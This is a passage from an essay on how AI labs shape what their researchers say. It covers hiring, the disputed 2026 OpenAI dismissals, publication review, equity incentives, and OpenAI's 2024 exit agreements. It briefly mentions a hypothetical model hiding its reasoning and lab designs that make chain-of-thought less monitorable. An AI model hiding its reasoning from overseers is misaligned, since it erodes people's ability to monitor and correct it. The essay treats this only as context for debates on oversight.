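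But a lab may hire a pessimist because it wants to develop their theory of how AI could go wrong. An applicant can infer little from this about how the same lab would react to a post accusing its managers of negligence. It is also easier to find the pessimists who got hired than those who were turned down or never applied. Economists study discrimination by sending employers matched applications that differ in one detail. In principle, someone could do the same here with two equally good candidates, only one of whom has criticised the lab, but the field is so small that a hiring manager would probably spot a made-up candidate quickly. Without such an experiment, the claim that labs penalise outspoken applicants rests on testimony and plausible reasoning.

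### The dispute over taking a public stance

Bagiński and Buteau addressed people who join labs to make AI safer but privately think the race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They argued that these people should say so publicly, while continuing to work at the labs if they think it helps. Governments can't easily coordinate on a halt if they don't know the experts want one. They pointed out that during the Cold War, the United States kept building weapons while making clear that it wanted an agreement to reduce them.

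They also argued that someone who quietly joins a lab to do good looks the same from outside as someone who joins for an interesting, well-paid job, and that a public statement would help to tell them apart because the speaker has something to lose by making it. So they wanted others in the field to praise people who join and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of those who join and don't. An applicant would then face pressure from both sides, since staying silent might please a lab but would make her friends more sceptical of her.

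Nanda disagreed with much of this. He doesn't think a ban is politically realistic or that alignment is so hard that every current approach is doomed. He argued that a public statement would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or be noticed and reduce his influence inside the lab. He thought an internal memo, or a frightening example posted in a popular company channel, would reach the people he wants to persuade with less risk. He also doubted that more than 50 lab employees would join a call for a halt, and thought so few would add little when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was already warning of the danger and the heads of the labs were not calling for a halt. That last point is weaker now, because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called in 2026 for AI development to slow down, although that is well short of a ban.

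Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing for a global halt, took the other side. He said that elected officials notice when researchers warn of danger but never ask to be stopped. He thought even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and suggested that researchers mention in passing, whenever they give an interview, that they'd prefer everyone to stop. If a lab withdrew someone's permission to speak publicly over such a remark, he would take it as a sign that the researcher could do better work elsewhere. Nanda replied that large companies aren't that coherent. He said the press office exists to avoid bad headlines, and its decisions are little evidence of whether the people who train the models will listen to a safety team.

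Nanda conceded that a viewer who assumed he was fully speaking his mind on a recent podcast might draw some wrong conclusions. He regards this as a real drawback, but one worth accepting.

The commenter who remembered the miasma of fear had once agreed with Nanda but later changed their mind. They argued that quiet influence achieves little in the long run, because most people are watching what everyone else thinks, and that it may even strengthen the taboo. As an example, they said that years of careful insider work in Washington mattered less than the sudden change in opinion after ChatGPT. Another participant seems to have read that example better, arguing that people changed their minds because they could see what the technology did. On that reading, the example is little evidence of whether brave statements work.

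One researcher who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now thought it premature, because a false alarm could use up political support needed later. Buteau replied that experts could say a coordinated stop would be better than the race, even if they didn't demand a pause now. Such a statement would stay useful for years, as the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI had.

Neither side had measurements. Nanda's case depends on conversations inside a company, which outsiders can't check, and Soares's depends partly on conversations with politicians that he doesn't describe in detail. But the case for internal persuasion is clearly weaker for someone who hasn't been hired. Nanda already has colleagues who listen to him, and he could lose that influence. A fellow who keeps quiet to protect her future influence gives up something she can say today for a position she may never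 get. Her post may not change much either, but she can publish it without being hired first.

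## Speaking while employed: dismissal, confidentiality and publication review

An employee who criticises her lab has more to lose than an applicant does, because the lab can fire her, and she would then lose her salary, her unvested shares and her access to the lab's internal evidence. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason.

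A lab also has less visible options than dismissal. It can take a researcher off a project or close her access to a model. She can still publish a general estimate of risk, but she learns nothing new about that model, and the change looks like routine security to outsiders. The lab can also refuse to let her publish a paper, or point out that her confidentiality agreement covers what she wants to say. In the second case, she may drop the subject without anyone outside the lab knowing she had raised it.

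### Punishing alarm and punishing leaks

A lab may punish an employee for saying something is dangerous or for revealing something she promised to keep secret, and a single message can do both. Suppose a researcher tells a friend at another organisation that her employer's unreleased model has started hiding its reasoning, and her employer fires her. The lab might have fired anyone who sent that message, or it might not have minded the message and wanted to get rid of a critic. It might also have objected to a real breach, but would have let a less troublesome colleague off with a warning. In that last case, the lab's stated reason is true, but the dismissal still punishes her for raising a concern.

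To tell whether a lab dismissed a researcher for breaking a confidentiality rule or for criticising the lab, one would compare her treatment with that of people who broke the same rule but had never criticised the lab. Outsiders can rarely do this, because they would need to know what she sent, what the rule was at the time and what happened to others who broke it. The lab keeps its personnel files private, partly because a detailed public accusation could get it sued. The researcher can't publish the message to show that it was harmless, because that might breach her agreement again.

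Even a fairly applied confidentiality rule will affect safety researchers more often than most of their colleagues. An engineer who speeds up training code has little reason to contact an outside evaluator, but some safety staff do so as part of their job.

### The case for secrecy

Labs do have secrets worth protecting. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. In January, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology on behalf of China. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some of OpenAI's internal systems,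 including its main code repository.

Rivals and foreign governments would especially like to know a model's architecture (its internal design). Anthropic gives this information extra protection even when it invites scrutiny. Under its October agreement with METR, Anthropic gives METR's staff access much like an employee's but tells its own people not to share architectures with them.

But OpenAI had not always guarded its secrets closely. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Staff had complained about lax security for years. In August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on improving security. So when OpenAI fired three safety researchers a few weeks later, it may have been enforcing rules it had only just begun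 to take seriously.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Before joining, they helped write a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes while working on a problem. People can read those steps and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. They and their co-authors argued that companies should preserve this ability, which researchers call monitorability.

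*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to rule these designs out. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

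Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Because Greenblatt was both an authorised investigator and an outside campaigner on model design, it is hard to say which of their conversations were part of Korbak's job.

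On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked several employees, including these three, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

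The Wall Street Journal first reported the news on 1 October. OpenAI told AFP that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI didn't name them or describe the information.

The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had objected to his using "unsanctioned channels", which sounds more like a complaint about using Signal than about talking to METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that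 it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story.

Wang's case had no obvious connection to outsiders. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, according to her account in Financial Express. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, it is unclear what the company objected to.

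### The letter and the reply

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied giving The Information its story and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on unmonitorable designs. They said that OpenAI had been writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that they had followed the norms of the time. If people could now be fired for behaviour that was normal a month earlier, they wrote, everyone at the company would have to guess what was allowed.

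In the letter, the researchers say little about OpenAI's motive and mostly ask it to keep its promises on outside evaluators, preserve monitorability and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They were blunter on social media. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

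OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't say what the breach was. They denied any link to safety concerns, said the company had never fired anyone for raising them, and promised to keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the letter on outside assessors and monitorability. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

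Both accounts are plausible. A real leak seems to have set off the inquiry, and an employer has reason to worry when it finds self-deleting messages between its staff and the suspected leaker. OpenAI had also trusted these critics with sensitive work, which makes it less likely that it wanted to silence them. But the three say they never got a written explanation, and the reason Wang remembers doesn't fit what the company said later. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, the charge looks like a pretext. Because the messages were deleted, neither side can use them to show whether the researchers leaked anything.

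A less sinister explanation also fits. OpenAI was tightening its security after a bad summer, and its safety researchers may have kept working in the old, informal way, breaking rules that the company had never properly explained. The dismissals would then be harsh and perhaps unfair, but not a punishment for raising the alarm.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's statement was compatible with anything from a pretext for firing whistleblowers to a breach so serious that the company had to fire them. He noted that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. He also noted that the company could have legal and practical reasons for not explaining itself.

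### The posts of 10 and 11 September

Three weeks before the news broke, Balesni wrote publicly that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The later news may mean that Korbak was wrong about being allowed to.

The sequence of events is much weaker evidence than it seems, because so many of their colleagues were saying similar things. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow the development of frontier AI. If nine in ten of the company's safety researchers had posted something alarming in September, and OpenAI had then fired three of them for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three had posted would be about 73 percent, so the coincidence would mean almost nothing. If only one in ten had posted, the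 chance would be one in a thousand. The true share isn't public, but among people who worked on safety it was probably much closer to nine in ten.

The posts don't show that OpenAI tolerates criticism, either. Korbak's remark shows what he believed on 11 September, when the leak inquiry may or may not have begun. He blames his dismissal on his internal warnings about monitorability, which bore directly on how the company designs its most valuable models, rather than on his public posts. The case is some evidence that OpenAI tolerates general estimates of risk, since so many of its staff made them and stayed. It is little evidence of how the company treats people who make claims about a particular model.

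### What followed

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had acted fairly, because a vague explanation can deter more speech than a harsh but clear rule. If the company had announced that it fired Korbak for sending a certain document over Signal, other staff could have avoided doing that. Since they don't know what he did, a cautious employee may avoid outside evaluators altogether.

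On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked for a promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire staff who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they set a deadline of 13 November. Greg Casar, who led the letter, was not neutral. He had said on the day the news broke that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

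The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, OpenAI's claim that it welcomes internal debate could be true but offer little reassurance, because the company can let employees object and then proceed as planned.

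The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, and all three researchers made the same complaint.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

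In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Office politics may therefore have been another motive.

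Aschenbrenner, unusually, was worried about too little secrecy. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that China could easily infiltrate OpenAI, and he sent it to some board members after a hacker got into the company's systems. Mowshowitz relays Aschenbrenner's account of what followed in *OpenAI #8*. According to that account, OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board, searched for a reason to fire him and settled on a document that contained nothing confidential. Aschenbrenner also says the company told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if he hadn't sent the memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman disputed this, telling The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

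If OpenAI did tell him that, his case is much stronger evidence of punishment for raising the alarm than the 2026 dismissals, because nobody would have to infer the motive from timing. But his own account is the only public evidence that it did. Much less is known about Izmailov. Silicon UK noted at the time that it wasn't clear what either man had supposedly leaked.

In January 2026, in a dispute that didn't involve a leak, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Outsiders have no way to check either account, and her opposition to the product doesn't rule out the alleged misconduct. Her objection was also about a consumer product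 rather than catastrophic risk.

Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, saw a pattern in such cases, in which the company gives a vague explanation and waits for people to forget. Several disputed dismissals are more suspicious than one, but the press covers them because the people dismissed were critics. When a lab fires an engineer who leaked a product plan and had no complaints about safety, few people hear of it. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can tell whether critics fare worse than other leakers.

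### Publication review

Labs also control what their researchers publish, which they can do without dismissing anyone. A researcher typically submits a draft, and colleagues check it for trade secrets, legal problems and sometimes anything that might embarrass the lab. The reviewers may approve the draft, ask for cuts, delay it or reject it. The public doesn't learn of a rejection unless the researcher complains.

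When Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025, he wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the economic research team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company, Wired reported that December. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. But OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also build solutions. That is fair to ask of a company, but it is a bad test for whether to publish a finding, because some problems have no solution yet and the public may need to hear about those most.

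Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, gave a milder account when he left in October 2024. He wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him.

Google DeepMind also tightened its review. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to persuade more people before publishing. Much of this was ordinary commercial caution, but former researchers said DeepMind was also reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models. A person close to the company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

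Publication review can make the public record too reassuring even if every researcher is honest and every published paper is correct. Suppose a lab's staff write ten papers about a model, seven reassuring and three alarming. If reviewers block two of the alarming ones, outsiders see one alarming paper in eight instead of three in ten. This mainly distorts the evidence about particular models, much as unpublished trials distort the evidence about particular drugs.

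Publication review may also keep the public from seeing evidence of flaws in a rival lab's product. One DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security vulnerabilities.

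## Equity and the price of speaking

An employee who loses her job at a lab may lose far more in shares than in salary. *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, puts OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 at an average of about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees. Very large packages for some top researchers raise that average, so most staff probably get less.

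Shares can make speaking expensive in four ways:

1. The company could cancel shares she has already earned. Vested equity is normally hers to keep, so this takes an unusual contract, such as the departure agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI.
2. She loses her unvested shares if the company fires her or she resigns in protest.
3. A private company could leave her out of its tender offers. She would still own her shares but might be unable to sell them.
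4. She gets poorer if her statement lowers the share price, even if she left the company years ago, though one post will rarely move the price enough to cost her much.

### A rule for deciding whether to speak

Imagine asking a researcher for the most she would pay to get her statement on the public record. Call that amount B. She speaks if

B > p × V + C

where V is the equity at risk, p is the chance that speaking costs her that equity, and C covers everything else, such as legal fees and lost friendships.

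Suppose a researcher has $2.0 million in total, including $1.7 million in lab shares that the company could take away, and she thinks there is a 5 percent chance it would do so if she spoke about risk. Her expected loss from speaking is 5 percent of $1.7 million, or $85,000. If she would lose nothing else, she speaks when doing so is worth more than $85,000 to her.

This treats every dollar as equally important, which is wrong when someone could lose most of what she has. Falling from $2.0 million to $300,000 might cost her a house, while a much richer person could lose the same $1.7 million and barely notice. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing. To find out how bad the threat is, one looks for the certain wealth W, in millions, that she would find exactly as good as the gamble:

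ln W = 0.95 × ln 2.0 + 0.05 × ln 0.3

This gives a W of about 1.819, so the threat is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $181,000, or 9 percent of her wealth. That is more than twice the expected loss. If speaking were worth $100,000 to her, she would speak if she considered only the expected loss, but the risk of near-ruin would keep her quiet.

The 5 percent is invented, and the real figure must vary a lot depending on the statement. At Anthropic, it is probably close to zero for a general estimate like Hubinger's but should be higher for a claim that managers knowingly released a dangerous model.

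### Threats that nobody carries out

The rule depends on the researcher's own estimate of the chance of losing her shares, which may be much higher than the true chance. Suppose publishing is worth $50,000 to the same researcher. With logarithmic utility, she stays silent if she thinks the chance is above about 1.3 percent, or one in 75. The company may have privately decided never to take anyone's shares, because doing so would look terrible. But she doesn't know that, and a contract that allows the company to take them could easily keep her estimate above one in 75.

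An effective threat also leaves very little evidence. If everyone who might provoke the company keeps quiet, it has nobody to punish, and its record looks the same as that of a company that would never punish anyone. So even if a lab has never cancelled a critic's shares, its power to do so may have silenced people. Giving up that power in writing would reassure staff much more than never having used it.

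### What unvested shares discourage

Unvested shares can be worth tens of millions of dollars even to someone who joined recently. In the New York Times report *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, Weinberg calculates that an employee who received options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would now have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it all vests. If those options vest evenly over four years and she is halfway through, she would give up the unvested half, about $33 million, by leaving.

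Unvested equity can influence a researcher even if nobody threatens her. It keeps vesting while she keeps her job, even if she criticizes the company, so it mainly discourages her from resigning. It discourages her from speaking only if she thinks that speaking could get her fired, or if her conscience would make her leave after speaking.

The vesting rules matter most to new staff. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before the end of Anthropic's six-month vesting cliff and left with no shares. OpenAI told staff in 2025 that it was dropping its own six-month minimum, so a new researcher there can now quit in protest and keep whatever has vested.

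The evidence that these incentives explain Anthropic's low turnover is weak. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* cites figures that the investment firm SignalFire published in May 2025. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 percent were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. DeepMind kept almost the same proportion as Anthropic, though its parent company went public two decades ago. Amodei credits Anthropic's mission, and he may be right, but one would expect a chief executive to say that. The figures also predate most of the rise in Anthropic's value, so they can't show how many people now stay for their shares.

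### Tender offers and lock-ups

OpenAI's staff still depend on share sales that the company arranges. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but said the listing might be a while off because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*).

In the meantime, OpenAI has let people sell large amounts of stock. Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune that about 400 current and former staff could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, a post for a share marketplace, reports that more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and that about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. Longport's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* describes another sale in 2026, worth about $7 billion.

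Anthropic's early share sales had tighter limits. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to 20 percent of each employee's shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, if they had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By early 2026 it was planning a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion and had cut the service requirement to one year, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports.

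All of these sales included former employees, which is decent evidence that the labs don't routinely exclude people for leaving. It is weaker evidence that they don't exclude critics, because the reported terms cover broad groups, and a company could leave out two or three people without the press noticing. Former employees also can't be sure that the next sale will include them.

Exclusion is usually a milder penalty than cancellation, since she may be able to sell later. In the decision rule, V would then be the difference between selling now and selling later, which can be negative. Anthropic's 2026 sale valued the company at $350 billion, and by the end of its first day on the stock market it was worth about $1.75 trillion, so anyone excluded from the sale would have ended up much richer as a result. But they couldn't have known that in advance, and someone who needed money for a house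 or a lawsuit might not have been able to wait.

A pending share sale can also make a whole workforce nervous about bad news. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, staff were weeks away from a sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected the sale to collapse or fetch a lower price. A researcher who published a damaging claim shortly before such a sale could cost herself and her friends money, and she might find their loss harder to face than her own.

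Once a company lists, a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling their shares for a set period. Anthropic's staged lock-up covers former employees as well as current ones. The company's seven co-founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year, although they may transfer up to 29 percent earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The schedule applies to whole groups, so it is poorly suited to punishing one critic, but it leaves everyone it covers exposed to the share price for months after they have become rich on paper.

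### Does a shareholder gain by believing the company is safe?

A researcher who owns shares in her lab doesn't get richer by changing her mind about AI risk. If she cared only about money, she would want an accurate view of the company's dangers so that she could sell before an accident or a lawsuit could wreck the share price. A comforting belief gives her peace of mind, because she can keep the job and the shares without feeling that she is helping to cause a disaster.

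For someone at Anthropic, the most comforting belief may be that AI is extremely dangerous and that a careful company therefore needs to stay ahead of careless ones. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary, reports that a former employee told The Washington Post that many staff think it "responsible" for the firm to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. Coxon told Mills that the company sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. A researcher who thinks this way can sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and still judge her own employer far too generously. She may also be right about her employer, even if the belief is convenient for her.

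The effect of a warning on the share price is just as unclear. A claim that a new model can break into almost any computer may frighten regulators, but it also advertises a powerful product. Owning shares in one lab could even give someone a reason to criticise a rival. Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, although he still holds equity in OpenAI and so could have had a reason to criticise only Anthropic.

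The size of each holding relative to the company also matters. Hill, the share marketplace, estimates that as many as 2,800 Anthropic employees hold more than $10 million each and about 600 hold more than $100 million, according to IBTimes Australia. A $10 million stake was about one part in 175,000 of the company at its first closing price, yet it may be nearly everything its owner has. She has little financial reason to promote the company's reputation, but a strong one to avoid anything that could cost her the shares. This seems more likely to make her withhold her views than to bias them.

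No published study seems to have tested whether lab staff with more equity give lower estimates of risk. A study could in principle compare pairs of researchers with similar views who joined a few months apart, before and after a jump in the company's valuation, and ended up with equity worth very different amounts. If the richer researcher became less worried over the following years in many such pairs, that would be fairly good evidence of motivated belief.

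### Donation pledges and divestment

Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. The company also matches employees' gifts. Mint reports that the match is less generous for staff who joined after 17 May 2024. For them, the company adds one share for each share they pledge, up to a quarter of their vested holding.

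A donor still has a reason to protect her shares, and in one respect a stronger one. Most people want to buy only so much for themselves, but a large charity can always use another million. Logarithmic utility therefore fits a committed donor badly. In the example above, she would count the threat as a loss of about $85,000, not $181,000, but each extra million would matter just as much to her as she got richer. Under the older three-to-one match, her charity would lose four shares for each share she lost before she could pledge it. If she planned to fund safety research with the money, she could sincerely conclude that keeping quiet would do more good than speaking.

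Some investors have gone further and given up their stake. KSL reports that Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved theirs into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The move matters for the field because the couple founded Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research. The nonprofit will presumably still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

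Some jobs in government and model evaluation require people to sell or donate their lab equity. US federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own investments, unless they have a waiver or exemption. No such general rule covers private evaluators and think tanks, so each employer decides for itself.

Once the official divests, she has no interest in the share price and the lab can no longer threaten her shares. But she is still bound by any contract she signed when she left the lab, and she may still hope to go back. Divestment is also awkward when the lab is private, because she may need a tender offer to sell at a fair price. She could then depend on the company she is about to regulate to help her comply with the rules. She could donate the shares instead, but many people with $10 million in equity would turn down the job, and governments would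 lose some of the applicants who know most about the labs.

### Staff who have already cashed out

The main objection to this argument is that money frees people to speak. Someone who has sold $5 million of shares can pay a lawyer, live without a salary and ignore the next tender offer.

The arithmetic partly supports this. The employee with $33 million in vested Anthropic stock has another $33 million unvested. If we again assume a 5 percent chance of dismissal for speaking, and logarithmic utility, the threat is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $2.2 million. That is twelve times the figure for the researcher with $2.0 million, but only 3.4 percent of the employee's wealth, compared with 9 percent of the researcher's. She can afford to speak if she cares at all about the public hearing her view.

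Some of the richest staff voice general fears about AI despite holding fortunes in lab shares. Weinberg reports that many early Anthropic employees have become increasingly alarmed, and that some signed a petition in July asking the US government to lead an effort to pace AI development. One signer, Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's models, warned that a rapid acceleration could be dangerous for society. But the petition was about the whole industry, and Amodei called for a slower pace two months later.

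Fewer employees have cashed out than their paper wealth might suggest. *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (SightsIn Plus, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 tender drew less interest from staff than investors had hoped, because many chose to keep their shares. Selling would have made them more independent of the company. Anthropic also had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its current staff have joined since then. Most of them have had little time to vest, let alone sell. The objection therefore works well for a few hundred early employees, but much less well for the people who now do most of the work.

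Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's 'Mission Vs Profit' Test*, Anthropic asks some job candidates how they would react if a safety decision hurt its stock, although two former employees dispute one version of the question. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so a good answer does little to predict what they would do with $10 million at stake.

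## The OpenAI departure agreements disclosed in 2024

An employer can't normally take back shares that an employee has already earned, but OpenAI threatened to do so in its exit terms from 2019 until May 2024. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing all their vested equity. They also had to promise not to tell anyone that the agreement existed. Five days later, in a second report for the news site Vox, Piper published several of the documents and showed who had signed them.

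### How the documents worked together

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which they could sell only in tender offers that the company ran. The documents new employees signed required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including vested ones. In a general release, a departing employee normally agrees not to sue over anything that happened during the job. A careful reader had no reason to expect a ban on criticism, and most people don't seem to have given the requirement much thought.

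The release that OpenAI gave people when they left was a much longer contract. It contained the lifelong nondisparagement term and made signers liable, without a cap, for any damages OpenAI suffered from a breach. In theory, a critical blog post could have cost its author more than she owned. Another term barred signers from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors. Some critics read this as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of these agreements, thought it meant only that signers couldn't steal OpenAI's business relationships.

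The signer also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". A researcher who had signed couldn't warn a friend who was planning to leave, so the friend might not see the contract until her own last week. The researcher also couldn't tell a journalist why she wouldn't comment.

OpenAI's power over the equity came from the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles it. Altman signed these papers on 10 April 2023, and under them former employees lost their vested equity if they didn't sign a general release within 60 days. The papers also let OpenAI cut the vested equity of anyone it fired to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and decide who took part in tender offers. The power over people it fired affected current staff too, because a researcher fired for criticising OpenAI could have lost her vested equity as well as the unvested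 shares she would lose at most companies.

### Seven days to sign

The incorporation papers allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a complicated contract. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Another lawyer, who drafts agreements like these, initially defended much of OpenAI's approach as standard practice but considered seven days unacceptable and said 21 was more typical.

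Most former employees gave in and signed. When one refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he wouldn't be able to sell them in future tender offers. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could bar someone from selling and still truthfully say that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

The second threat, exclusion from tender offers, was also harder to fight. To enforce the nondisparagement term, OpenAI would have had to sue a former employee for criticising it, which would have looked terrible. To exclude that employee from a tender offer, it only had to leave them off the list, and the employee would then have had to sue OpenAI. Several people with legal training doubted that the release was enforceable, because employees had agreed to sign one without seeing its terms. Employees may have agreed only to an ordinary waiver,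 rather than to whatever OpenAI chose to include. But a contract can deter people even if it would fail in court, since finding out is expensive.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

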